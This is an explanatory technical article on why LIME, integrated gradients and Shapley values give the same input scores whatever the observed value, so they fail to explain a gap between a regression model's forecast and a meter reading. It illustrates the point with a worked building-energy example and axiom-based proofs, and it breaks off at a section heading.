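# Why LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values can fail to explain a gap between prediction and observation

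## Explaining a prediction and explaining a prediction error

A regression model estimates a number from a set of inputs. Building managers, for instance, use such models to forecast electricity consumption from the weather, the hour and the day of the week, and then compare the forecast with the meter reading. Ide (2024), in *Explaining what went wrong*, a seminar talk at Columbia University, described a building owner who found a large gap between the two, suspected the air conditioning and asked IBM for advice. A common next step is to run an attribution method, which gives each of the model's inputs a number that users read as that input's share in the result.

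It is easy to confuse why a model predicted a value with why the observation differs from that value. Suppose the model forecasts 300 kilowatts for a hot Thursday afternoon and the meter shows 180. The heat and the working day may well explain the forecast. But that explanation would be the same if the meter had shown 300 or 420, so it doesn't explain the 120-kilowatt gap.

LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values, the three best-known attribution methods for regression, explain a prediction, but users often apply them to a prediction error. In *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) proved that the standard forms of these methods return the same input scores regardless of the observed value, and that subtracting the observed value from the prediction first does not change this. They call such methods "deviation-agnostic".

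### Terms

Here f is the model, x is its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and y is the observed value for the same case. The model's prediction is f(x), and the deviation is f(x) − y. The deviation is +120 kilowatts in the example, and it is negative when the building uses more than the forecast. An attribution score is the number a method gives to one input as its share in the quantity the user wants to explain, which may be the prediction, the deviation or the anomaly score.

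An anomaly score measures how unusual a case is. The standard choice, which Idé and Abe adopt, is the negative log-likelihood:

a(x, y) = −ln p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability density of the observed value given the inputs. A model that returns a single number supplies no such density, so the user has to add one. The usual assumption is that y follows a Gaussian distribution around the prediction, with variance σ². The score then becomes

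a(x, y) = (y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

If σ is 30 kilowatts, the gap of 120 kilowatts is four standard deviations and the score is about 12.3. If σ is 120 kilowatts, the same gap is only one standard deviation, which is unremarkable, and the score falls to about 6.2. Because the deviation is squared, a gap of 120 kilowatts in either direction gives the same score. The Gaussian assumption applies only to the errors, so consumption itself can have one peak by day and another by night while the errors still follow a single bell curve. For a group of cases, such as the 24 hourly readings of one day, the score is the average over the group. Attribution normally begins once the anomaly score passes a threshold.

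LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) queries the model at many random points near the case, fits a linear function to the outputs and reports its slopes, one per input. Integrated gradients starts from a reference case called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the case being explained, and divides the resulting change in the prediction among the inputs. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory and treat each input as a player. An input's score is the average change in the prediction when its value is added to those already known. SHAP is a widely used framework for computing Shapley values.

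### Models that the user cannot open

Idé and Abe work in what they call the doubly black-box setting, where the user can send any input to the model and see its prediction, but can't see the model's internals or training data. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), a longer companion paper, distinguishes this from a white-box setting, where the user can see both, and a grey-box setting, where the user can see the internals but not the training data.

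They also explain that a building's monitoring system combines components for heating and ventilation, sensing and data management, which often come from different vendors and contain proprietary technology. The owner of the whole system may therefore have no first-hand knowledge of its prediction model. Even a user who has the source code is in much the same position if they do not understand the algorithm. Not all industrial users face this problem. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), a study of attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) such as water treatment plants, assumes an operator who can read every parameter of the model.

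Restricted access narrows the choice of method. LIME only needs to query the model. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, which the user must pick from prior knowledge, and Shapley values need the distribution of the inputs, which normally comes from the training data. In the building project that Idé and Abe report, LIME was the only one of the three methods they could run. Not having the training data also makes it hard to tell a badly trained model from an unusual case, as *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2021) points out.

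The methods are deviation-agnostic because of how they compute their scores, so even a user with the full code and all the data would run into this limitation.

### Where a deviation can come from

A gap between forecast and meter can have at least five sources, and they call for different repairs.

- The model may be poor. Perhaps its training data held few hot Thursdays, or it fitted them badly.
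- An input reading may be wrong. A temperature sensor stuck at 35 degrees produces a high forecast on a mild day.
- The observed value may be wrong, because the meter failed or the database stored the reading under another hour.
- The inputs may lack a variable that matters. Idé and Abe traced the anomalies in their building to public holidays, which the model's calendar did not contain.
- It may be chance. Even with a perfect model and Gaussian errors, about two of the 720 hourly readings in a month will miss the forecast by more than three standard deviations.

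The condition of the air conditioner, which the owner suspected was failing, is one of the missing variables. Because it is not among the model's inputs, these methods can never give it a score, even though it is the most interesting cause in the example.

In their 2021 paper, Idé and colleagues name two sources of a gap between prediction and observation, a sub-optimal model and an outlying case, and say that scoring the inputs would help the user with either. In the companion paper, Idé and Abe consider the case where the observation itself is wrong. They treat y as a random variable, so ordinary measurement error does no harm, but they concede that an error far outside the range p(y | x) allows would leave the problem "ill-posed to any attribution methods".

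All five sources can produce the same x, f(x) and y, so a method that uses only one case and some model queries cannot distinguish between them. At best, it can identify inputs worth checking. Ide acknowledges in his talk that, with so many unknown factors, the data scientist cannot definitively pinpoint the root cause, and that attribution is probably the safest thing to offer.

### The definition and its history

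Let Aᵢ(x, y) be the score that a method A gives to input i in the case (x, y). Idé and Abe call A deviation-agnostic if

Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y + D)

for every model f, every case (x, y), every input i and every shift D. The shift moves only the observed value. The model and the inputs stay as they are.

Since D can be any number, it can equal the deviation, f(x) − y. The shifted observation is then f(x), and the equation becomes Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, f(x)). A deviation-agnostic method therefore gives a badly mispredicted case the same scores it would give if the prediction had been perfect. The temperature in the example gets the same score whether the meter shows 180 kilowatts or 300.

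When a user applies a method to f alone, the property is trivial because the calculation never uses y. The theorems go further because Idé and Abe apply each method to the deviation itself, F(x, y) = f(x) − y. This apparent remedy fails because the observed value y enters F only as a constant, which drops out of the input scores.

A deviation-agnostic method may still explain predictions very well. A trivial change can also make a method no longer deviation-agnostic without making it more informative. For example, multiplying every LIME slope by the deviation would make the scores change with y, but the inputs would keep their relative weights and the user would learn nothing new about them.

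The claim appeared before its name did, in a paper that Idé and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in February 2021. They introduced likelihood compensation, a method that scores each input by the correction that would make the observed value y likely. They objected that LIME does not use y, so using it "amounts to assuming that the model is always right". For a fair comparison, they also applied LIME and Shapley values to the deviation, and named the results LIME+ and SV+. They remarked that both can be proved "invariant to the translation in f", meaning that the scores stay the same when a constant is added to f, but the paper contains no proof. Subtracting y from f adds such a constant, so the scores do not depend on y. The remark does not cover integrated gradients, which Idé and colleagues set aside as a method for classification whose need for a baseline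 makes it less useful in practice.

The proofs appeared in the two 2023 papers. The companion paper, an early version of which was submitted to a journal on 8 May 2021, proves the property for integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, but describes it only in words. The other, from the data-mining conference KDD in August 2023, defines the property formally and restates the three theorems. Ide repeated the result in his 2024 talk, including the point that explaining f(x) − y instead of f(x) changes nothing.

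All of this comes from one group at IBM Research, which uses the property to argue for its own replacement methods. That hardly matters for the theorems, since each proof takes a few lines and any reader can check it, but it matters more for the claim that the three methods are unsuitable for explaining anomalies, which is a judgement about what users need.

### What applied studies have explained

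Idé and Abe cite three studies that apply Shapley values to anomalies: sensor faults, crop yields and unusual warranty claims. The citations show that people use these methods when something looks wrong, but the studies differ in which quantity the scores divide up, and Idé and Abe's descriptions only partly match the studies on this point.

After an alarm in an industrial control system, operators would have to check many sensors, which is impractical when false alarms are frequent. Hwang and Lee (2021), in *E-SFD*, therefore use SHAP to display the sensors that behave abnormally. According to Fung and colleagues, Hwang and Lee apply SHAP only to the feature with the highest prediction error. Fung and colleagues use the same technique in their own comparison because the available implementations of LIME and SHAP expect a model with a single output, whereas a detector of this kind predicts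 every sensor and actuator at once. SHAP then explains the prediction for the chosen sensor, and the observed value affects only which sensor is chosen. The model's inputs are earlier readings, so the scores would stay the same even if that sensor's current reading were further from the prediction.

The warranty study is harder to classify. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) worked with a large car manufacturer that wanted to improve its cost monitoring. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. Records that it reconstructs badly count as anomalous. Antwarg and colleagues write that they explain the anomaly score, but their algorithm applies SHAP to predictions. It picks the features with the largest reconstruction errors and computes SHAP values for each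 feature's reconstructed value. It then compares the recorded value with the reconstruction to label the inputs. If the recorded value is higher, inputs with negative SHAP values "contribute" to the anomaly, because they pushed the reconstruction down and away from the record, and inputs with positive SHAP values "offset" it. If the recorded value is lower, the labels swap.

One of their illustrations is a prescription for a large amount of painkillers for a 30-year-old man. The sorting step uses the fact that the recorded amount is above the reconstructed one, but not the size of the difference. The deviation therefore supplies only a sign, while the sizes of the scores describe the prediction. The formal definition does not quite fit this case because it keeps x fixed while y changes. An autoencoder takes the recorded amount as one of its inputs, so changing that amount would also change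 the reconstruction.

*Extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Regressor and Shapley Additive Explanation* (Mariadass, Moung and colleagues, 2022) has only a weak connection to anomalies. It forecasts annual crop yields in Malaysia with an ensemble of decision trees and uses SHAP to find the features that matter most in the forecast, among them average temperature, average rainfall and pesticide. Because the task is to explain predictions rather than prediction errors, using a deviation-agnostic method is not a problem. Idé and Abe cite the paper for explaining unexpected observations, but its stated purpose is to provide accurate forecasts for farmers and policymakers.

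Other work explains a measure of error instead of the prediction. Fung and colleagues apply the gradient-based methods in their comparison to the model's mean squared error, which keeps the observed values in the calculation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Processes* combines SHAP with a monitoring index, a single number for how abnormal the state of a process is. The three theorems are about f(x) − y and do not cover either choice.

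## How each method loses the observed value

A model with two inputs is enough to see where y disappears when a user applies one of the three methods to the deviation, F(x, y) = f(x) − y:

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

Let x₁ be the temperature and x₂ the humidity, independent of each other and each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Consumption is measured relative to its average. For a hot and rather humid hour, x = (2, 1), the model predicts 7. If the meter reads y = 10, 7 or 4, the deviation (prediction minus reading) is −3, 0 or +3, respectively. A user would hope for different scores at y = 10 and y = 4, and for zeros at y = 7, where there is no gap to explain.

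None of the proofs needs f to be linear. The linear model only keeps the arithmetic short.

### LIME

Call LIME's simple local model g. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the method, choose the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L adds up the squared differences between f and g over random sample points, each weighted by π. The weight shrinks with the point's distance D from the case, as exp(−D²/w²), where w sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues allow g at most K inputs. Finding the best K exactly is intractable, so they choose the inputs with the lasso and then fit the slopes by ordinary least squares. The lasso is a linear regression with an added penalty on the absolute size of the slopes, which sets weak slopes to exactly zero.

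The original method switches parts of a case on and off, for instance by deleting a word from a text or greying out a patch of an image. For numerical inputs, Idé and Abe vary the numbers themselves and use a single lasso fit. Their version for the deviation has four steps:

1. Draw about 1,000 random points x⁽¹⁾, x⁽²⁾, … near x.
2. For each point, compute zₙ = f(x⁽ⁿ⁾) − y.
3. Find the intercept β₀ and the slopes βᵢ that minimise (1/N) Σₙ (zₙ − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾)² + ν Σᵢ |βᵢ|, where N is the number of points and ν the strength of the penalty.
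4. Return the slopes as the scores.

Step 2 subtracts the same y at every point, because nobody has measured the building's consumption at a thousand invented combinations of temperature and humidity. Writing out zₙ in the loss of step 3 gives

(1/N) Σₙ (f(x⁽ⁿ⁾) − (y + β₀) − Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾)² + ν Σᵢ |βᵢ|

The observed value now appears only in the sum y + β₀. If y rises by 3, the fit can lower β₀ by 3 and leave everything else unchanged. The penalty applies to the slopes but not to β₀, so this adjustment does not increase the penalty. Step 4 then discards β₀, the only fitted coefficient that depends on y.

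In the example, F is the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ − y, and LIME recovers it exactly when the penalty is negligible. The slopes are (3, 1) for all three meter readings, and the intercept is −10, −7 or −4. A stronger penalty changes the slopes by the same amount for all three readings. In a large sample whose points vary independently with variance 1, each slope shrinks by ν/2, so ν = 0.5 gives (2.75, 0.75) and ν = 2 gives (2, 0). At ν = 2 the explanation omits humidity, whether the model was right or wrong about this hour.

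The comparison assumes that LIME uses the same sample points each time. When f is not linear, a new random sample will usually change the slopes slightly, and a user who reruns LIME after correcting a meter reading may mistake that random change for an effect of the correction.

The distance weights and the limit of K inputs in the original method don't affect the argument. The weights depend on a point's distance from x, not on y. The lasso and least-squares steps can both absorb y in an intercept, so they select the same inputs and give them the same slopes whatever y is. The intercept would also absorb y if the example switched inputs on and off, as the original does. The scores would then change to (6, 1), if "off" means setting an input to its average of 0, because removing the heat lowers the prediction by 6.

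#### Why the intercept must be free

Idé and Abe's proof covers only the version of LIME whose simple model includes a constant. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write LIME this way, with a constant φ₀, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Ribeiro and colleagues write the simple model as g(z′) = w · z′, a weighted sum with no constant.

Without one, the slopes themselves have to make up for −y. Suppose a program fits F with no intercept and no penalty to a large sample of points scattered around (2, 1) with variance 1. Least squares then gives the slopes

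(3, 1) − (y/6) · (2, 1)

which is (−0.33, −0.67) for y = 10, (0.67, −0.17) for y = 7 and (1.67, 0.33) for y = 4. This version is not deviation-agnostic, but it is no better at explaining the gap. It gives non-zero scores at y = 7, where the prediction was perfect, and its scores depend on where the zero of each input's scale happens to lie. Switching a temperature from Celsius to kelvin would change them. If the program first measures every point from x, so that the sample averages zero, the slopes return to (3, 1) for every y.

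A penalty on the intercept has a similar effect. Lowering β₀ to match a higher y would then change the penalty, so part of the adjustment would shift to the slopes. Standard software avoids both problems. The *Ridge* regression routine in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, fits an intercept by default and penalises only the weights. A custom LIME implementation that treats the constant as another penalised input would not give the theorem's result.

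#### Why convexity is not quite enough

Idé and Abe end their proof by arguing that the lasso solution is unique because the loss is convex. Convexity doesn't guarantee this, since a convex function can reach its minimum at many points.

Suppose the model uses temperature readings from two sensors, and the sampling always changes both readings by the same amount. If the best total slope is 3, the fit can give the two sensors slopes of 3 and 0, 1.5 and 1.5, or 1 and 2. All these choices produce the same predictions, and their absolute values add up to the same penalty, so they are equally good solutions for the lasso.

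The theorem still holds with a small correction. For any fixed set of slopes, the lowest loss the fit can reach by adjusting β₀ is the same for every y. Slopes that minimise the loss at y = 10 therefore also minimise it at y = 4, so the set of minimising slopes is the same for every y, even when it has more than one member. A solver could still pick different members of that set for different values of y, for example if it starts from a different guess. A solver that first subtracts the average from the zₙ removes y before it computes any slope, so it will return the same slopes each time.

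This problem should be rare. With 1,000 points, a dozen inputs and independent random changes to each, no input in the sample is a linear combination of the others. The squared error is then strictly convex in the slopes, so the solution is unique.

### Integrated gradients

LIME's slopes describe the model only near the case, which can hide how the prediction came about. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so a score based on the slope would give the input no credit, although the prediction is 1 higher than at x = 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the slopes along the path from a baseline to the case.

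With b for the baseline, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The point b + t(x − b) moves in a straight line from the baseline at t = 0 to the case at t = 1. The integral is the average slope of f with respect to input i along that line, and the factor in front is how much input i changes from the baseline to the case. A score is therefore in the units of the prediction, whereas a LIME slope is in units of prediction per unit of input.

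In the example, the baseline is (0, 0), an hour of average temperature and humidity. The slopes are 3 and 1 everywhere, and the inputs differ from the baseline by 2 and 1, so the scores are 2 · 3 = 6 and 1 · 1 = 1.

#### Completeness

These scores add up to 7, which is the prediction for the case minus the prediction at the baseline. That holds in general, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the property completeness:

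IG₁ + IG₂ + … = f(x) − f(b)

For the proof, let h(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the prediction along the line. By the chain rule, h changes at a rate equal to the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of the scores. It also gives the total change in h, which is h(1) − h(0), or f(x) − f(b). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives completeness the same way, using the fundamental theorem of line integrals.

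For this argument, Sundararajan and colleagues require f to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers most neural networks. A random forest does not qualify because its prediction is flat between jumps. Its exact derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so every score would be zero even when the predictions at the case and the baseline differ greatly. Users of such models have to estimate slopes over wider steps, and completeness then holds only approximately.

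#### Applying it to the deviation

Replace f by F. The only place where the function enters the formula is its derivative with respect to an input, and

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂y/∂xᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The last derivative is zero because y is a recorded number and stays at 10 while the calculation moves the temperature from 0 to 2. The integrals for F and f are therefore identical, and the scores are (6, 1) for all three readings.

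Idé and Abe use a slightly more general calculation. They give the observed value a baseline too, y⁰, and move it from y⁰ to y while the inputs move from b to x. This doesn't change the inputs' attributions, because the slope of F in the direction of the temperature is the slope of f, whatever the value of y.

A user who can only query the model has to estimate the derivatives, and y cancels there as well. The usual estimate nudges one input by a small amount h and divides the change in the function by h. For the deviation, the numerator is

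(f(x + h) − y) − (f(x) − y) = f(x + h) − f(x)

with h added to that one input. The equality of the scores is thus exact even when the slopes themselves are rough.

Completeness also makes the failure easy to spot. For F, the scores add up to

F(x, y) − F(b, y) = (f(x) − y) − (f(b) − y) = f(x) − f(b)

The user wants to divide up a deviation of −3, 0 or +3, but each time receives scores that total 7. Anyone can quickly check their own system by comparing the total of the scores with the deviation. A match would prove little, though, because f(b) may happen to lie close to y.

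#### The choice of baseline

The scores depend heavily on the baseline, even though they don't depend on y. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), illustrates this with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives ½. From (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both answers are correct, but they explain different changes. In the running example, a baseline of (1, 1) gives scores of (3, 0), and a baseline equal to the case itself gives (0, 0).

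For images, the customary baseline is an input for which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) likewise describes the baseline as an uninformative input with a score near zero. f(b) is then close to zero, so the scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. Energy use has no equivalent of the black image. A temperature of zero degrees, for example, is not neutral because it describes a cold day. Idé and Abe also point out that data with several peaks may have no clearly defined default value.

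A common way round the problem is to average the scores over many baselines. Idé and Abe call the result the expected integrated gradient:

EIGᵢ = E[IGᵢ], with the baseline b drawn at random from the distribution of the inputs

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) calls the same quantity distributional IG and gives the matching form of completeness, in which the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(b)], the prediction for the case minus the average prediction. In the example, the temperature gets a score of 3 · (2 − 1) = 3 with a baseline temperature of 1 and 3 · (2 + 1) = 9 with a baseline temperature of −1, which average to 6. Averaging over the full distribution also gives (6, 1), because the model is linear and the inputs have mean 0.

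Each baseline b drawn from past records has its own observed value y⁰, so Idé and Abe average over the joint distribution of b and y⁰. But the quantity they average, the slope of f times a distance, contains neither y nor y⁰, so the result is the same as averaging over the distribution of b alone.

Averaging over baselines also requires a sample of typical inputs, which the doubly black-box setting does not provide. Points near x cannot replace that sample, because if every baseline lies close to x, each distance xᵢ − bᵢ is close to zero and so is every score.

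### Shapley values

In their conference slides, Idé and Abe describe LIME as a local gradient, integrated gradients as an increment from a reference point, and Shapley values as "something mysterious". A Shapley value is an average of simple differences, although its formula looks complicated.

A coalition S is a set of players, which here means inputs whose values are known, and v(S) is the prediction one can make from those values alone. Since the model cannot run with blanks, something has to fill in the absent inputs. The marginal version draws them from their overall distribution and averages the predictions:

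v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here x_S contains the known values from the case, and X_rest contains the random draws. v(∅) is the average prediction, since no input is known, and v equals f(x) when all inputs are known.

The Shapley value of input i is then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the coalition S, and the sum covers every coalition that doesn't contain i. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the M inputs join one at a time in random order. Idé and Abe write this weight differently, averaging over all coalitions of each size and then over the sizes from 0 to M − 1, but the two forms are equal.

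There is some confusion over names here. Idé and Abe say that they use the "conditional expectation" version, yet their integrals fill in the absent inputs from the marginal distribution, so the theorem they prove is about marginal Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP through conditional expectations and then replace them with marginal ones on the assumption that the inputs are independent. The inputs in the example are independent, so the two versions agree. (Conditional Shapley values can behave differently when y itself carries information about absent inputs.)

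#### Applying them to the deviation

For the deviation, every coalition's value becomes the average of f(x_S, X_rest) − y. The observed value is the same in every draw, so the average is simply v(S) − y. For the four possible coalitions in the example, this gives:

| Known inputs | Prediction, f | Deviation, y = 10 | Deviation, y = 7 | Deviation, y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −10 | −7 | −4 |
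| temperature | 6 | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| humidity | 1 | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| both | 7 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

With two inputs each weight is ½. In the column for y = 10, temperature raises the value from −10 to −4 when it joins first and from −9 to −3 when it joins second. Both steps are 6, so its score is 6. Humidity raises the value from −10 to −9 or from −4 to −3, so its score is 1. The other columns start from different numbers but contain the same steps. In symbols, y drops out of each bracket before any averaging takes place:

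(v(S ∪ {i}) − y) − (v(S) − y) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The observed value y cancels because it is a separate term in F. Idé and Abe justify this step by saying that F is linear in y, but linearity alone isn't enough. The function x₁y is also linear in y, yet its Shapley values change with y because y multiplies an input.

Lundberg and Lee also give a shortcut for linear models with independent inputs. The score of input i is its coefficient times its distance from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which again gives 3 · (2 − 0) = 6 and 1 · (1 − 0) = 1. They set φ₀ to the model's constant term, which is correct only if the inputs average zero, as they do here. In general, φ₀ must be the average prediction for φ₀ and the scores to add up to f(x).

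#### Efficiency

The Shapley counterpart of completeness goes by the name of efficiency:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = v(all inputs) − v(∅) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

In any one ordering, the inputs join one after another, and the changes they cause add up to the value with all inputs known minus v(∅). This total is the same for every ordering, so the averages also add up to it. Idé and Abe prove this by counting coalitions. In the sum of all scores, a coalition of k inputs that is neither empty nor complete appears with a plus sign when an input joins to form it, and with a minus sign when another input joins it. The total weight for each sign is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of size k, so the terms cancel and only the empty and complete coalitions remain.

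For the deviation at y = 10, the scores sum to −3 − (−10) = 7. Here −3 is the deviation for this hour, and −10 is the deviation the same meter reading would show against the average prediction. Efficiency often gives users confidence that an explanation is complete, and the scores do fully account for the difference of 7. But that difference is the change from −10 to −3, so the scores don't account for the gap of −3 itself.

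SHAP's output does contain y, in the base value, where few users would look for it. Lundberg and Lee describe the scores as leading from this base value, which is the average prediction, to the prediction for the case. For F, the base value is −10, −7 or −4, depending on the reading. A chart that prints the base value will therefore differ between the three readings, although the bars for temperature and humidity stay the same length.

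#### What happens when software estimates the scores

Exact calculation soon takes too much computation as the number of inputs grows. A model with 12 inputs, like the one for the office building that Idé and Abe studied, has 4,096 coalitions, and the value of each is an average over many filled-in cases. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. Beyond that, programs estimate the scores, usually by drawing random orderings. The estimates are noisy, but each is an average of differences between two model outputs, and y cancels in every difference. With the same random draws, the estimated scores for f and F are therefore equal too.

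Like LIME, Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression. It fits the coalition values, with a variable for each input that is 1 if the coalition contains it and 0 if not. The weights are infinite for the empty and complete coalitions, so the constant φ₀ must equal v(∅), and the sum of φ₀ and the scores must equal the value with all inputs known. For the deviation at y = 10, φ₀ must be −10, and φ₁ + φ₂ must be −3 + 10 = 7. The other two coalitions have equal weight, and the regression fits them exactly with φ₁ = 6 and φ₂ = 1. At y = 4, φ₀ is −4 and the scores are again 6 and 1.

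Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example because the model is linear, but they can differ when it isn't. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). x₁ is the smaller input along the straight line from the baseline to the point, so integrated gradients assigns it the whole change of 1. A Shapley calculation that sets absent inputs to their baseline assigns each input ½, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Subtracting a meter reading from the function would change neither result, so the deviation doesn't help us choose between them.

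### Counting the observed value as an input

The definition of deviation-agnostic covers only the scores of the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. One could object that this guarantees the result, since F also takes y as an argument, and a method that divides up F should give y a share too. With that share included, the scores do depend on the observation.

Suppose y counts as a third input with a baseline of 0, which is average consumption in the example. The slope of F in the direction of y is −1 everywhere, and y travels from 0 to its observed value, so integrated gradients gives it

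(y − 0) · (−1) = −y

Shapley values give the same number if absent values of y come from a distribution with mean 0. Whenever y joins a coalition, it changes the value by −y, whatever the other members are. The scores are now:

| Observed value | Temperature | Humidity | Observed value's own score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | −10 | −3 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | −4 | +3 |

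The scores now add up to the deviation because the model predicts 0 for an average hour and the baseline for y is also 0, so the deviation at the baseline is 0. With a general baseline y⁰, the observed value's score is −(y − y⁰), and the scores add up to the deviation of the case minus the deviation at the baseline. For the averaged versions, the total equals the deviation if the model's predictions are right on average.

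The objection is correct about the accounting, but it doesn't help the building owner. The meter reading affects only its own score, and temperature and humidity get the same scores as they would if the method were explaining the prediction alone. A reading of 10 contributes −10 because F subtracts it, which the owner knew before running the method.

If LIME's sampling varies y along with the inputs, the fitted slope for y is −1, whatever the meter showed. The intercept no longer includes the reading, because F is now exactly 3x₁ + x₂ − y, with no constant term. LIME then returns (3, 1, −1) with an intercept of 0 for all three hours, so the observed value does not appear in the output.

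Choosing another baseline for y changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. The most tempting choice is the model's own prediction, 7, because the change from baseline to observation is then the error itself. At y = 10, the observed value receives −(10 − 7) = −3, while temperature and humidity keep their 6 and 1. This −3 is exactly the deviation, so the method restates the gap without explaining it.

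## Why the three methods share this property

The observed value drops out of all three proofs, though at different points, because the meter reading, y, is fixed for a given case. The gap f(x) − y is therefore the model's output plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the attributions that any of the three methods produces.

### Ignoring an added constant

Write A(f) for the scores that a method A gives to the inputs of f at the case x, and suppose that

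A(f + c) = A(f) for every model f and every constant c

A user who applies A to the deviation computes A(f − y). If A ignores constants, then A(f + c) = A(f), and setting c = −y gives A(f − y) = A(f) for any meter reading y. Any such method is therefore deviation-agnostic.

The converse also holds for a method that receives y only as part of f(x) − y. If such a method is deviation-agnostic, then A(f − y) = A(f − y − D) for every model f, every y and every shift D. Setting y = 0 gives A(f) = A(f − D), so the method ignores constants. Users can therefore test an attribution program whose code they can't read by adding 100 to every output of the model, rerunning the program with the same random seed, and checking whether the scores change.

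A method for explaining predictions should give the same scores when a constant is added to every prediction. The running example measures consumption relative to its average. Measuring total consumption instead would add the same number of kilowatts to every prediction, which should not change the temperature's score.

### Linearity and the dummy axiom

Researchers often recommend attribution methods by listing axioms, properties that any good method should have. Two of them are enough to make a method ignore constants. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, state them as follows, although they call the second one sensitivity:

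- Linearity: A(f + λg) = A(f) + λA(g) for any two models f and g and any number λ.
- The dummy axiom: if changing an input never changes the model's output, that input's score is zero.

A constant c is itself a very simple model, and no input affects its output. By the dummy axiom, A(c) is zero for every input. By linearity,

A(f + c) = A(f) + A(c) = A(f)

Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both axioms. Sarpong and Commey recount that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one formula satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, efficiency and symmetry (equal scores for players who contribute equally to every coalition). Anyone who chooses Shapley values because of these axioms therefore also chooses a deviation-agnostic method.

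Shapley's theorem concerns games in which the empty coalition has value zero, so the first step is to subtract v(∅) from the value of every coalition. In the running example, with x = (2, 1), the four coalitions are then worth 0, 6, 1 and 7 whether the meter reads 10, 7 or 4. This subtraction removes the observed value before the total is divided, so other division rules from game theory must also give the same scores for all three readings. One such rule is the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

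LIME with a lasso penalty isn't linear, even though adding a constant to the model doesn't change its slopes. At a penalty strength of ν = 2, it returns slopes of (2, 0) for 3x₁ + x₂. If it were linear, doubling the model to 6x₁ + 2x₂ would double the slopes to (4, 0), but the penalty again subtracts 1 from each slope, giving (5, 1). The two-axiom argument therefore doesn't apply to LIME, whose slopes are unaffected by constants only because its free intercept absorbs them.

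#### What completeness adds

The argument does not use completeness, which alone fixes only the total of the scores. A complete method could in principle move credit from temperature to humidity as y changes, as long as the sum stayed at 7.

Together with the other two axioms, completeness leaves very little freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for a smooth model, any method with all three properties gives input i the score

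∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − bᵢ) + remainder

where the slope may be taken at any chosen point and the remainder is the method's score for the curved part of f. A linear model has no curved part. Every method that satisfies the three axioms therefore gives (6, 1) in the running example, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

#### Giving up one of the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau find completeness and the dummy axiom too restrictive, for reasons unrelated to observed values, and keep only linearity. One method they build this way scores each input by fixing it at its value in the case and averaging the model's output over the other inputs. Applied to the deviation in the running example, with averages over the inputs' own distribution, the method gives temperature a score of 6 − y and humidity a score of 1 − y. These scores depend on the meter reading y, but it shifts every score by the same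 amount. At y = 10, temperature gets −4 and humidity −9, while an input that the model never uses, such as the day of the month, gets −10, the largest score in magnitude.

A method can also keep the dummy axiom and give up linearity, for example by dividing the deviation itself in the ratio of the integrated gradients, 6 to 1. At y = 10 the scores are about −2.57 and −0.43, at y = 7 both are zero, and at y = 4 they are about 2.57 and 0.43. The scores add up to the deviation, as a user would hope, but their ratio still comes entirely from the prediction. Temperature therefore gets six sevenths of the blame whether the building used more or less than predicted.

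Neither example explains the gap well. They show that dependence on y is easy to produce, and that a useful method also needs a reason for preferring one input to another.

### The integrated gradient family

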